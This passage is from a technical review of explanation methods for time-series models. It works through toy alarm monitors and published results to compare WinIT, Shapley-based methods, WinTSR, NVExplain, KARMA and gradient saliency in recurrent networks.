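Leung and colleagues used three draws (L = 3) and report that more draws did not improve performance significantly, but individual scores can still be noisy. Suppose the toy monitor's generator gives every step a 5 per cent chance of a spike. With unlimited draws, removing steps 5 to 7 would leave an alarm probability of 0.068, and the spike would score 1.82. With three draws, there is an 86 per cent chance that none has a spike at step 5, which gives a score of 1.92. If one does, the score drops to 1.28. This noise can average out over a benchmark and still mislead someone reading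 a single patient's scores.

The generators also take time to train, about 36 hours for all features and all five training runs on the hospital data, according to the notes with Leung and colleagues' code. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) criticises this dependence on generators as too demanding for live monitoring. For recurrent networks, it instead repeats the last known value, as many hospital systems already do when a reading is missing. This needs no training and would give the right answer for the toy spike. But if a feature had been rising steadily, repeating its last value would make the expected next rise look like new information.

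### The scores for one prediction add up

For a fixed prediction time b, the last N observations of a feature receive scores. Written out, their sum is

$$\sum_{a=b-N+1}^{b} I(a,b) = \big[R(b-N+1,b) - R(b-N+2,b)\big] + \dots + \big[R(b-1,b) - R(b,b)\big] + R(b,b)$$

Every removal effect except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{a=b-N+1}^{b} I(a,b) = R(b-N+1,b)$$

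The scores therefore add up to the effect of removing the feature from the whole window. With N = 3, the toy monitor's scores for the prediction at step 7 are 1.92 for step 5 and 0 for steps 6 and 7, and removing feature 1 from all three steps also has an effect of 1.92. With N = 2, only steps 6 and 7 receive scores, and they sum to zero because the spike at step 5 is outside the window.

This result is a form of completeness, and it holds for all three distances. It also fixes the problem with one-at-a-time deletion, which gave the heart rates a total of zero and would give the oxygen readings a total of 5.76. The prediction difference can't exceed 2, so a feature's total for one prediction can't either.

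The identity holds even when the estimates are poor. WinIT calculates each removal effect once and uses it in two neighbouring scores, so any error in it cancels in the sum. Scores that add up correctly are therefore no evidence that the generator is good or that three draws are enough.

The sum also covers only one feature at a time. In the earlier example of circulatory failure, the alarm needs both a high lactate result and low blood pressure. Removing either one has an effect of 1.92, and so does removing both, but the two features' totals add up to 3.84.

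### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently at each step. At step 7, a monitor outputs 0.98 if the values at steps 6 and 7 differ and 0.02 if they match (an exclusive-or rule). The real values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is 0.98. If WinIT removes the value at step 7, half the substitutes match the value at step 6 and half differ from it, so the average prediction is 0.50 and the removal effect is 0.96. Removing both values gives the same average and the same effect, so I(7,7) is 0.96 and I(6,7) is zero.

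The prediction depends equally on the two values, but WinIT assigns the entire score to the later one. FIT produced the same result in a similar case. WinIT measures the effect on the right prediction, but the earlier value still scores zero because it has no effect once the later one is removed. A longer window would not change this.

A reading can also have a large effect that the subtraction hides. Suppose a patient's predicted risk at step b is 0.5. Removing the heart rate from steps a to b gives 0.7, and removing it from steps a + 1 to b gives 0.3. The reading at a therefore lowers the risk from 0.7 to 0.3, and later readings raise it to 0.5. But 0.7 and 0.3 are equally far from 0.5, so both removal effects are 0.4 and the score is zero, even though the reading at a changed the predicted risk by 0.4. The score is also zero with the KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

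Let $Q_a$ be the prediction after removing the feature from a to b. By the triangle inequality,

$$|I(a,b)| = |R(a,b) - R(a+1,b)| \le \|Q_a - Q_{a+1}\|_1$$

The score can understate how far the reading moves the prediction but can't overstate it. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is exact when both removals shift the prediction in the same direction. When they shift it in opposite directions, the shifts partly or fully cancel in the score.

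Changes can also cancel within a single removal, because WinIT averages the predictions before it measures the distance. If the original prediction is 0.5, and half the substitutes give 0.7 and half give 0.3, the average is still 0.5 and the removal effect is zero, although every substitute changed the prediction by 0.2.

Scores can also be negative. Suppose the reading at step 6 raises a patient's risk by 0.3 and the reading at step 7 lowers it by 0.3, for a final risk of 0.5. Removing step 7 gives a risk of 0.8, an effect of 0.6. Removing both steps gives 0.5 again, an effect of zero. So I(7,7) is 0.6 and I(6,7) is −0.6. The two scores sum to zero, as the identity requires, even though both readings changed the risk.

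The reading at step 6 raised the risk, even though its score is −0.6. A negative score means only that removing one more reading brought the prediction closer to the original. If the two readings had swapped roles, the scores would be the same. Kim and colleagues object that WinIT measures the size of an effect but not its direction, and the minus signs make this easy to overlook.

The generator can produce negative scores even when there are no opposing readings. In the toy monitor with a 5 per cent chance of a spike at each step, the generator has two chances to draw a spike early enough to set off the alarm at step 7 when steps 4 to 7 are removed, but only one when steps 5 to 7 are removed. The longer removal therefore has a slightly smaller effect, and the ordinary reading at step 4 scores −0.09.

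For a yes-or-no outcome, subtracting probabilities instead of distances removes some of these problems. The score becomes the alarm probability after removing a + 1 to b minus the alarm probability after removing a to b. The reading in the 0.7 and 0.3 example then scores −0.4, and the two opposing readings score +0.3 and −0.3. The scores still add up, now to the original probability minus the probability with the whole window removed. But the earlier value in the exclusive-or example still scores zero.

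Even with a signed score, substitutes can also contradict the rest of the record. WinIT's generator uses the other features only up to step a − 1, but the model receives their real values through step b. Suppose a finger sensor records a patient's pulse separately from the heart monitor, and both rates jump from 80 to 130 at step 5. To remove the heart rate from step 5 on, the generator uses the first four steps and produces values near 80. The model then receives a heart rate near 80 with a pulse of 130. If its training data included no such combination, the change in its output may reflect the contradiction more than the value of the heart rate.

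FIT's generator avoids this particular clash because it uses the readings that FIT keeps at the current step. But if WinIT's generator were also given the pulse of 130, it would generate a heart rate near 130. The prediction would hardly change, and the heart rate would get almost no credit even if the model didn't use the pulse at all.

*DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) compared the two approaches on models that predict how long patients will survive. One version took substitutes from other patients, ignoring the readings it kept. The other predicted each missing value from all features at the previous time step. On artificial data with known attributions, the second version halved the error for one model, from 0.0064 to 0.0032, but doubled it for another, from 0.0135 to 0.0273, which is about the same error as random scores. It did worse on that model even though the known attributions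 also came from substitutes that preserved the links between readings, which should have favoured it.

The choice of substitute can also change which time steps get credit. On records of patients with a liver disease, the first version assigned nearly all the credit for the second model's predictions to the last time step, while the version that used the previous step assigned more to earlier readings. The correct attributions for real records aren't known, so this comparison can't show which version was right.

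### One removal order or many

WinIT always removes the latest reading first and works backwards, and the result for exclusive-or depends on this order. If it removed the value at step 6 first, that value would get a score of 0.96 and the value at step 7 would get zero.

Shapley values avoid the choice by averaging over every order. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let w(A) be the effect of removing a set A of readings, and let $A_\pi(a)$ be the readings that come before a in a removal order π. With k readings in the window, the Shapley value of the reading at a is

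$$\phi_a = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\pi}\big[\,w(A_\pi(a) \cup \{a\}) - w(A_\pi(a))\,\big]$$

WinIT's score is the term in this sum for the order from latest to earliest. Zhao and colleagues prove that the contributions along any single order add up to the total effect, so completeness does not depend on averaging over orders.

Averaging gives two inputs equal credit if they make the same difference in every combination. The two exclusive-or values do, so each gets 0.48. This property is called symmetry, and *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the conditions that together define the Shapley value.

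The table compares the three approaches on the examples so far, assuming that substitutes are ordinary values, except in the last row, where they are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each cell lists the scores for steps 5, 6 and 7.

| What the prediction at step 7 depends on | Deleting one reading at a time | WinIT | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spike at step 5 | 1.92, 0, 0 | 1.92, 0, 0 | 1.92, 0, 0 |
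| At least one of three high heart rates | 0, 0, 0 | 1.92, 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 |
| All three low oxygen readings | 1.92, 1.92, 1.92 | 0, 0, 1.92 | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 |
| The values at steps 6 and 7 being different | 0, 0.96, 0.96 | 0, 0, 0.96 | 0, 0.48, 0.48 |

WinIT's scores make sense as an account of when the evidence became sufficient. One high heart rate is enough to trigger the alarm, so the first gets the credit, while low oxygen takes three readings, so the third gets it. A trained generator would move some credit to earlier steps, because after two low readings it would predict another. The scores are misleading as an account of which readings the prediction depends on, because they give zero to two of the three oxygen readings even though a change in any of the three would have cancelled the alarm.

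Shapley values share the credit more fairly, but they give the heart-rate and oxygen examples identical scores, even though any one high heart rate would have been enough and all three low oxygen readings were necessary. Comparing WinIT's scores with the results of one-at-a-time deletion would distinguish the two cases.

Removing the latest readings first is also practical, because every removed stretch then runs up to the prediction and no real reading of the same feature comes after a substitute. A generator that uses only past readings can therefore keep the feature's own values plausible. Other orders could put an invented heart rate of 80 just before a real one of 131, and avoiding that would require a generator that also uses later readings.

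### What averaging costs

For one feature, one prediction and a window of ten steps, WinIT needs ten removals. Leung and colleagues timed it and confirmed that its run time grows in proportion to the window's length. Exact Shapley values for the same ten readings require removing every possible combination of them, for a total of 1,023 removals. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) reports that k inputs require up to $2^k$ different model runs, even if the program stores and reuses each result.

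Testing every combination of inputs is infeasible when each feature at each time step counts as a separate input. One of the weather models used by Zhao and colleagues reads 14 features over 24 hours, or 336 inputs, which gives $2^{336}$ combinations, a number with 102 digits. They therefore sample random orders of the inputs. Each order takes 337 model runs, and their detailed results use 32 random orders plus the reverse of each, so explaining the forecasts from one day of data takes about 21,600 runs.

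Averaging the scores from one removal order and its reverse can improve them without much computation. The average gives the exact Shapley values if inputs affect the result only singly or in pairs. In the exclusive-or example, removing the latest value first gives 0 and 0.96, removing the earliest first gives 0.96 and 0, and the average is the correct 0.48 each. For a ten-step window, this would take 19 removals instead of WinIT's ten. The average is not exact when inputs act in larger groups. For example, the three oxygen readings would get 0.96, 0 and 0.96 instead of 0.64 each. Zhao and colleagues found that a single pair of orders was exact for a linear forecaster, as their proof implies, but the benefit varied among nonlinear models and was small for one transformer.

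Other methods reduce the number of inputs. *ShaTS* (2025) puts inputs into groups and samples combinations of each size, because an exact value for just one of ten groups would need 512 combinations. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) first scores each feature's whole history, then divides only the important histories into shorter and shorter intervals. This took 41 to 80 per cent less computation than WindowSHAP, an earlier method that groups neighbouring time steps. Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that the first pass may discard a feature that has little importance overall but a strong effect at one moment. It could therefore miss a single spike with a delayed effect.

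OrdShap also averages over different orders of the data itself. Hill and colleagues rearrange the readings, for example by moving a blood test later in a patient's record, to separate the effect of a reading's value from that of its position. An exact calculation for ten readings would combine 1,024 subsets with 3.6 million arrangements, so they rely on sampling too.

DeltaSHAP is the fastest of these methods. In Kim and colleagues' tests on intensive-care data, WinIT took 15 times as long. DeltaSHAP averages over 25 random orders. It is faster partly because it includes only the readings from the newest time step, but that makes it a single-step score, so it would miss the toy monitor's spike.

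## Combining effects over a window of time steps

WinIT calculates a pairwise score for an observation and each of the next N predictions, starting with the one at the observation's own step. A map of a whole patient record usually has room for only one number per observation, so Leung and colleagues take the average:

$$\mathcal{I}(a) = \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{b=a}^{a+n_a-1} I(a,b), \qquad n_a = \min(N,\, T-a+1)$$

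Here T is the last step of the record. The number of predictions in the average, $n_a$, is N except near the end of the record, where fewer than N remain.

The toy monitor's spike at step 5 has a pairwise score of 0 at steps 5 and 6 and 1.92 from step 7 on, because the alarm stays on. With N = 2, the average is 0 because the window includes only steps 5 and 6. With N = 3, it is 1.92 ÷ 3 = 0.64. With N = 10, eight of the ten scores are 1.92 and the average is 1.54. In general, an effect of size E that begins d steps after the observation and then persists has an average score of E(N − d)/N if N is larger than d, and zero otherwise.

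### What the mean rewards

The table compares the toy monitor with three variants. The last column gives the largest pairwise score in the window instead of the average.

| Effect of the spike | Mean, N = 2 | Mean, N = 3 | Mean, N = 5 | Mean, N = 10 | Maximum, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm starts two steps later and stays on | 0 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| Alarm starts two steps later and lasts one step | 0 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.92 |
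| Alarm starts at once and lasts eight steps | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| Alarm starts 12 steps later and stays on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the mean over the window favors observations with lasting effects. Widening the window from 3 to 10 steps more than doubles the score of a spike whose alarm stays on, but cuts the score to 0.19 if the alarm lasts a single step. The spike with the brief alarm would then rank below an observation that scores 0.20 by raising the alarm probability by just 0.10 on all ten predictions. This ranking seems reasonable for a forecast of death in hospital, since a reading that raises the predicted risk for ten hours is probably more informative than one that raises it for an hour. But for an alarm that calls a nurse to the bedside, a single step may be all that matters.

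Leung and colleagues tested the maximum as an alternative to the mean on their hospital mortality model. They removed the 5 per cent of observations with the highest scores and measured the drop in the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The drop was 0.078 with the mean and 0.066 with the maximum, each with a standard deviation of 0.008. Removing the top 50 observations from each patient's record gave drops of 0.076 and 0.063. They suggest that an observation affecting several predictions is more important than one affecting a single prediction.

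Noise could also explain the gap. With only three draws from the generator, every pairwise score contains some error. If an observation has no effect and the errors in its ten scores are independent and normally distributed, the mean of the ten will be close to zero, but the largest will average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Taking the maximum therefore moves irrelevant observations up the ranking, and we can't tell from the comparison on hospital data whether the gap comes from this problem or from a real advantage of rewarding persistence.

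The mean can also hide effects because pairwise scores can be negative. An observation that scores 0.6 for one prediction and −0.6 for the next averages zero. Averaged scores also lose completeness for individual predictions, because each one combines scores for several predictions. Only the total over the whole record still has a simple meaning. Apart from the shortened windows at the end, it is the effect of removing the feature from the last N steps, summed over all predictions and divided by N.

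### Observations near the end of the record

The shortened average makes late observations hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a reading immediately sets off an alarm that lasts one step. With N = 10, the reading scores 0.19 in the middle of the record but 1.92 at the last step, where the average includes only that step's prediction. Delayed effects can instead score too low near the end of the record. If the toy monitor's record ends at step 6, the spike scores zero for any N because the alarm hasn't gone off yet.

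This matters most in live monitoring, where the record always ends at the current step. With N = 10, the spike scores 0 at steps 5 and 6, 0.64 when the alarm starts at step 7, and 0.96 a step later. The score reaches its final value of 1.54 at step 14. A nurse who checks the scores when the alarm sounds would see less than half the final value, and an observation from the current step would have only a single-step score. The averaged score is better suited to reviewing a completed record.

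### Choosing the window size

No setting of N detects every delay. A window of N predictions covers lags from 0 to N − 1, so an effect that first appears at a longer lag adds nothing to either the mean or the maximum. A very large N covers longer lags but dilutes brief effects in the mean. For example, detecting a one-step alarm that occurs 30 steps after the observation requires a window of at least 31 predictions, and the mean score is then only 0.06.

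*ATEMPO* (2026) describes a related problem in choosing which past data to give a forecasting model. A window long enough to include a signal from 30 steps ago also includes the 29 steps in between, most of which may be useless and can obscure the signal when training data is limited. The method estimates how much information a source series adds as its history gets longer, then subtracts the estimates for neighbouring lengths to find when the information arrives. WinIT's difference score uses the same kind of subtraction, but *ATEMPO* measures relationships in data and does not explain a trained model.

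The experiments on window size provide little evidence about dilution. WinIT's stable performance on Delayed Spike beyond N = 3 is expected, because the label stays at 1 once it has changed. The correct observation therefore has a lasting effect, and its score should keep growing as the window widens. A version whose label returned to 0 after one step would be a much harder test of large windows.

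Leung and colleagues also varied N from 1 to 20 on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Their model predicts death from 28 vital signs and laboratory values, recorded hourly for 48 hours. The AUC drop increased with N and then levelled off, and results were similar over a wide range of window sizes and under three rules for removing observations. The exact choice of N is therefore less of a concern for this task. The same may not hold for other tasks, because here a reading that bears on a patient's survival may well affect many consecutive predictions.

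Run time grows only linearly with the window size N, so Leung and colleagues recommend trying several sizes, but they leave an automatic way of choosing N to future work. Comparing sizes also requires a measure of which scores are best. The correct answer is known for Delayed Spike, but hospital records require something like the AUC drop. The measure used to choose N therefore affects which delays the method can detect.

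A single N may also be wrong for some features. A blood-pressure drug might act within minutes and an antibiotic over a day. WinIT scores each feature separately, so each could have its own N, but the scores would then be averaged over different numbers of steps. A brief effect of a given size would score five times as high with N = 4 as with N = 20.

### Windows over inputs

WinIT's prediction window runs forward from an observation, along a row of the pairwise influence table, while a look-back window runs backward from a prediction, up a column. The two lengths are chosen separately, but the look-back length can limit how long a prediction window is useful. If a model uses only the last W steps for each prediction, making the prediction window's length N larger than W only adds zeros to the average.

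An explanation method can also search for the part of the input that matters. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (Sood and Craven, 2022) does this with a method called TIME, which exchanges a feature's values between patients and measures how much the model's error increases. TIME then uses binary search to find the longest stretches at the start and end of the record that can be exchanged with little effect. The steps between them are the feature's important window.

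Suppose TIME examined the toy monitor's prediction at step 20, with spikes possible at any step. Swapping feature 1's readings at steps 19 and 20 would not change the prediction, because a spike at either step could not yet have set off the alarm. The important window would therefore end at step 18, and the gap between it and step 20 would show the two-step delay. WinIT's average does not include this timing information.

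Sood and Craven applied TIME to a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital from 76 features over 48 hours. TIME identified 31 important features, and their windows nearly always covered the more recent hours. When they retrained the network with only those features and windows, its area under the curve was 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for 31 randomly chosen features and windows. However, TIME describes a model's behaviour across many patients and assumes one continuous window per feature. If a model used a feature only at hours 2 and 40, TIME would return a window that also included the hours between them.

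### Weighting features by their time step

WinTSR scores every observation in the look-back window for one prediction. It extends temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), not WinIT, despite the similar name. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues introduced TSR in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020).

Ismail and colleagues had trained networks on artificial data with 50 features and 50 time steps, where they knew which observations were informative. Attribution methods often found the right time steps but then marked nearly every feature in those steps as important. TSR therefore scores time and features separately:

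1. Set all features at one time step to zero, recompute the attribution map, and add up the changes in it. The total is that step's time relevance.
2. If the time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one feature to zero, recompute the map again, and add up the changes. The total is the feature relevance.
3. Multiply the two.

For a convolutional network, adding TSR to plain gradients raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block was always in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when its position varied. TSR takes a lot of computation because it needs a new attribution map for every step and for every feature in each step that passes the threshold. A 50-by-50 input could require 2,550 extra maps.

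Islam and Fox (2025), in *WinTSR*, avoid these repeated maps by measuring changes in the model's output directly. Let X be the input window, $X_{\setminus l}$ the same window with random values for all features at position l, and $X_{\setminus j,l}$ the window with a random value for feature j at that position only. The score is

$$\phi_{j,l} = |f(X)-f(X_{\setminus l})| \times |f(X)-f(X_{\setminus j,l})|$$

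WinTSR also normalises the first factor, the time relevance, across the window. It draws the random values from a normal distribution, so it doesn't need a trained generator. A window of 96 hours and five features takes 96 runs for the time relevance and 480 for the feature relevance, plus one run on the original input.

Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods on three tasks: forecasting electricity use, forecasting road traffic, and predicting patient death on MIMIC-III. They used five models, including a linear model, a recurrent network, a transformer and a forecaster built on a pretrained language model. They measured how much the output changed when they masked the top-scoring inputs, and how little it changed when they kept only those inputs. WinTSR had the best average rank on every task, with 1.4 on electricity, 1.4 on traffic and 2.4 on MIMIC-III. It was 32 to 367 times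 faster than TSR, and about as fast as WinIT on the transformer, where WinTSR took 6.3 minutes and WinIT took 6.2.

The most informative comparison is with feature ablation, which replaces one observation at a time and so amounts to WinTSR without the time relevance. Feature ablation came second on all three tasks, with average ranks of 2.6, 2.8 and 3.6. On electricity data, masking the transformer's top inputs changed its forecast by 12.7 with WinTSR, 10.7 with feature ablation and 8.8 with WinIT. Integrated Gradients reached 16.1 but did much worse when only its top inputs were kept. On MIMIC-III, WinTSR had a small advantage over feature ablation, but for the linear model, feature ablation's top inputs had the larger effect. Weighting by time step seems to help, but much of WinTSR's performance comes from replacing observations one at a time.

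It also has the weaknesses of removing one step at a time. In the earlier example with three high heart rates, replacing everything at any one step leaves the alarm on, so the time relevance of every step is zero and so is every score. Islam and Fox present replacing single observations as an advantage over WinIT because it takes less computation, but it misses repeated information like this.

Multiplication causes a further problem when features at the same step have opposite effects. If one reading raises a patient's risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, replacing both may leave the prediction unchanged. The time relevance is then zero, so both readings score zero. If only one feature matters at each step, the two factors are equal before normalisation, and their product is the square of the feature's effect. The scores for effects of 0.9 and 0.3 then differ by a factor of nine instead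 of three, so WinTSR's scores are useful for ranking observations but not for measuring how far each one moved the prediction.

### What a single number discards

Each WinTSR score belongs to a known prediction, so the lag between an observation and its effect is still visible. WinIT loses the lag when it averages over the window. With N = 10, a spike that sets off a lasting alarm after two steps scores 1.54, and so does a spike that sets off an immediate alarm lasting eight steps. A doctor checking whether a monitor reacts in time would want to distinguish these two cases. The average also doesn't identify which prediction an observation affected. If the alarm goes off twice in ten steps, a high score could refer to either alarm.

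The pairwise scores contain the missing information, and WinIT already calculates them before averaging. Showing a patient's full table for every feature would overwhelm most readers, but a program could use the average to select a few observations and then show their rows. For a particular alarm, it could show the column instead. This would require no additional model runs, but selecting by the average would still miss an observation whose positive and negative scores cancel.

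### Keeping lag and horizon separate

Models that forecast many steps at once add another time dimension, the horizon, which runs from when the model issues its forecast to the future step being forecast. The lag still runs from the observation to when the model issues its forecast. Yesterday's temperature might affect the forecast for the next hour but not the forecast for the same time tomorrow, and a single score per observation would average the two effects.

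Zhao and colleagues' TempShap method calculates a Shapley value for every input and every forecast step. They tested it on artificial data with 24 input steps, numbered from the oldest, where one feature was informative only at steps 8 to 11 and another only at steps 16 to 19. The estimated importance was centred at 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true centres of 9.5 and 17.5. In a separate test, they made a feature's influence shrink by 15 per cent with each forecast step, and the estimates followed the decline.

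The results were less clear on real data. Zhao and colleagues explained nine forecasting models for weather, power-transformer temperature and exchange rates, and most of the lag profiles were nearly flat. No type of network consistently relied on more recent inputs than the others. TempShap's main scores also measure how much an input reduced the forecast error, so they can't explain a forecast until the true outcome is known.

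Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, take a cheaper route through the model's internal representation of its input, called an embedding. They slide the input window forward one step at a time and measure how far the embedding moves at each step, written $m$. For a forecast issued at step t, the score of lag j at horizon h is

$$S(j,h) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-i}\, e^{-i/s_h}$$

The constant $s_h$ increases with the horizon, so forecasts further ahead give more weight to older changes. A final step converts the scores for each horizon into shares that add up to 1.

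Li and colleagues tested this on MOMENT, a large pretrained forecasting model, with 128 lags and 72 horizons. A horizon passed if replacing its top-ranked lags changed the forecast enough, and clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked lags did. NVExplain's pass rate on weather data was 96.3 per cent, against 64.8 for TimeSHAP, an earlier Shapley method for sequences. On exchange rates it was 88.9 per cent, where the best competitor reached 83.8, and the two methods tied at 99.1 on power-transformer data. Integrated Gradients did better on influenza data, with 76.1 per cent against NVExplain's 67.1. NVExplain took between 2 and 15 seconds, and TimeSHAP took between 20 and 159.

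These results are hard to interpret because every term in the formula's sum is zero or positive, so the score can never fall as the lag gets longer. If the last three movements, most recent first, are 2, 1 and 1, and $s_h$ is 1, then lags 1, 2 and 3 score 2, 2.37 and 2.50. The oldest lag would score highest for every input and every horizon. Yet Li and colleagues describe their example map for weather as concentrated on recent lags, so the program they ran may differ from the published formula.

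Even with a corrected formula, the horizon affects the scores only through $s_h$, which the user sets in advance. The scores never use the forecasts. A smooth change across horizons may therefore reflect the chosen constants rather than anything the model learned. The method also needs access to the model's embeddings, which many commercial systems don't provide. Li and colleagues offer an optional second stage that fits simple linear models to the forecasts, but this stage lowered the pass rate on all four data sets. On the weather data, the rate fell from 96.3 to 72.1 per cent.

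KARMA, the method in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, starts by measuring how much history a model uses. It keeps the last K steps of each input, replaces everything older with a fixed stretch of values, and records the average change in the forecast. The smallest K that keeps this change below a chosen tolerance becomes the history length. For a network that forecast Beijing air quality from 24 hours of data, the history length was four hours. This procedure selects a window size automatically, but the window covers inputs, and someone still has to set the tolerance.

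KARMA then sorts values into a few bins, such as low, medium and high, and estimates the probability of each forecast bin after each binned history. To score a variable at one lag, it varies the variable's value at that lag across the bins and measures how much the forecast probabilities shift. The scores across lags form a lag profile for each variable. In the Beijing example, the variables that mattered had their largest influence one hour back, and dew point was the most important.

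On five artificial linear systems with known coefficients, KARMA's rankings had correlations of 0.77 to 0.94 with the truth, and WinIT's had 0.72 to 0.94. The WinIT rankings used its pairwise scores for the final prediction, not its average. On the largest system, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.77 and 0.76. Results on real data varied more. In a test that replaced the most important quarter of the time steps, KARMA scored 0.63 to 0.71 on power-transformer data, and WinIT scored at most 0.09. But for one Beijing network, WinIT scored 0.29 and KARMA 0.18. No method exceeded 0.06 on exchange rates, perhaps because they move almost randomly and give a model little useful history.

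The number of possible histories limits KARMA to fairly small problems. Eleven variables with three bins each over four hours can form about $10^{21}$ histories, so KARMA estimates probabilities only for those that occur in the data. The experiments also forecast only one step ahead. A supplement extends the method to longer horizons, but the evidence so far covers only lag.

KARMA's averages can hide rare delayed effects. Its profiles describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set, not for one patient or forecast, and its test for history length also uses an average. Suppose an old spike changes the forecast by 1, but only one input window in 100 contains such a spike. Removing it adds only 0.01 to the average change, compared with a tolerance of 0.049 in the Beijing example, so KARMA could cut off that part of the history and report an influence of zero.

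## Gradients through time and learned masks

WinIT misses any effect that begins after its prediction window ends, but gradients don't have this limit. One backward pass through the network calculates the derivative of the prediction at step b with respect to every earlier observation. This fills a whole column of the pairwise influence table without a generator.

### The derivative at each lag

For a recurrent network, the chain rule follows the observation's effect through the chain of states:

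$$\frac{\partial y_b}{\partial x_a} = \frac{\partial y_b}{\partial s_b}\left(\prod_{t=a+1}^{b}\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}\right)\frac{\partial s_a}{\partial x_a}$$

The last factor measures how strongly the observation changes the state at its own step. Each factor in the product measures how much of a small change in one state carries over to the next, and the first factor measures how strongly the final state affects the prediction. The product has one factor for each step of lag. (In a real network the state contains many numbers, so the factors are matrices.)

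Suppose the state halves at every step before the new reading is added, and the prediction equals the state:

$$s_t = 0.5\,s_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad y_t = s_t$$

Every factor in the product is 0.5, so the derivative is 0.5 at lag 1, 0.03 at lag 5 and about 0.001 at lag 10. Replacing a reading of 10 with 0 lowers the prediction ten steps later by 10 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.01. Because the model is linear, this drop equals the derivative times the change in the reading, so the small gradient correctly reflects how much the influence has faded.

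### Small gradients with large influence

A gradient can also be small because the output has flattened out around the actual input, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calls saturation. Suppose a monitor has a gate that sets its memory to

$$m = \sigma(2(x_a - 5)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The memory then stays the same, and the alarm probability is 0.02 + 0.96m. A reading of 10 sets the memory to 0.99995 and the alarm probability to 0.98. A small change in the reading has almost no effect, because the gate is already almost fully open. The derivative is about 0.00009 at every lag, less than a tenth of the halving example's derivative at lag 10. Yet replacing the reading with 0 would lower the alarm probability from 0.98 to 0.02.

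In this example nothing fades in storage. The gradient is lost in the last factor of the chain, where the reading enters the memory. Saturation can also occur in the storage itself. Suppose the memory, which is now also the prediction, follows

$$s_t = \sigma(10\,s_{t-1} - 5 + x_t)$$

With no input, this memory settles at either 0.007 or 0.993. A reading of 10 switches it from the lower value to the upper one, where it stays. Near the upper value, each step multiplies a small change by about 0.07, so the derivative falls almost to zero within a few steps even though the effect of the reading remains.

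| Type of memory | Derivative at lag 0 | Derivative at lag 10 | Fall in the prediction at lag 10 when 0 replaces a reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at every step | 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Saturated gate, then unchanged | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.96 |
| Holds itself near 0.993 | 0.006 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.99 |

Gradients would shrink with lag for both the first and third memories, although only the first has lost any information. Removing the observation distinguishes the two.

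### Vanishing saliency

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied this problem in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store. Saliency here means the absolute value of the gradient. They approximate each step's factor as

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t\,(1-\tanh^2 c_t)\,f_t$$

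Here h is the LSTM's output at each step and c is its stored memory. The forget gate f is the share of old memory the LSTM keeps, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory it outputs. None of the three factors in the product can exceed 1, so the product shrinks as the lag grows. With f = 0.95, o = 0.9 and c = 0.5, each step multiplies the gradient by 0.67, which leaves 2 per cent after ten steps.

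This approximation probably overstates how much of the gradient is lost. An LSTM also passes its memory directly from step to step, multiplied only by the forget gate, and on that path 60 per cent of the gradient would remain after ten steps. How fast the gradient vanishes therefore depends a lot on the learned forget gates.

Ismail and colleagues tested trained networks on artificial sequences of 100 steps and 100 features. Each sequence was random noise, except for a block of informative features that identified its class. They compared the saliency map with this block using weighted Jaccard similarity, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match.

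| Network | Early block: similarity (accuracy) | Middle block: similarity (accuracy) | Late block: similarity (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The plain LSTM's result for the early block is weak evidence of a fault in gradients. With two classes, an accuracy of 53.4 per cent is close to guessing, so the network had hardly learned to use the block and there was little influence to find. The middle block is a better test because the network classified 98.6 per cent of sequences correctly, so it must have carried information from the block to the end, about 30 steps later. The similarity was still zero to three decimals.

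Max pooling takes the highest value of each unit over all time steps, which gives early steps a short path to the prediction. Its similarity was still nearly zero, perhaps because the gradient passes only through the step where each unit peaked. The similarity measure also depends on the size of the gradients, so a map that marked the right steps with very small values would score close to zero.

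To keep the saliency of early readings from vanishing, Ismail and colleagues changed the network by adding input-cell attention. A plain LSTM receives only the newest readings at each step. With input-cell attention, it receives weighted averages of all readings so far, using weights the network learns. Early readings can then reach later steps directly instead of only through a long chain of states. When they added attention only to the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer than in the plain LSTM but still vanished eventually.

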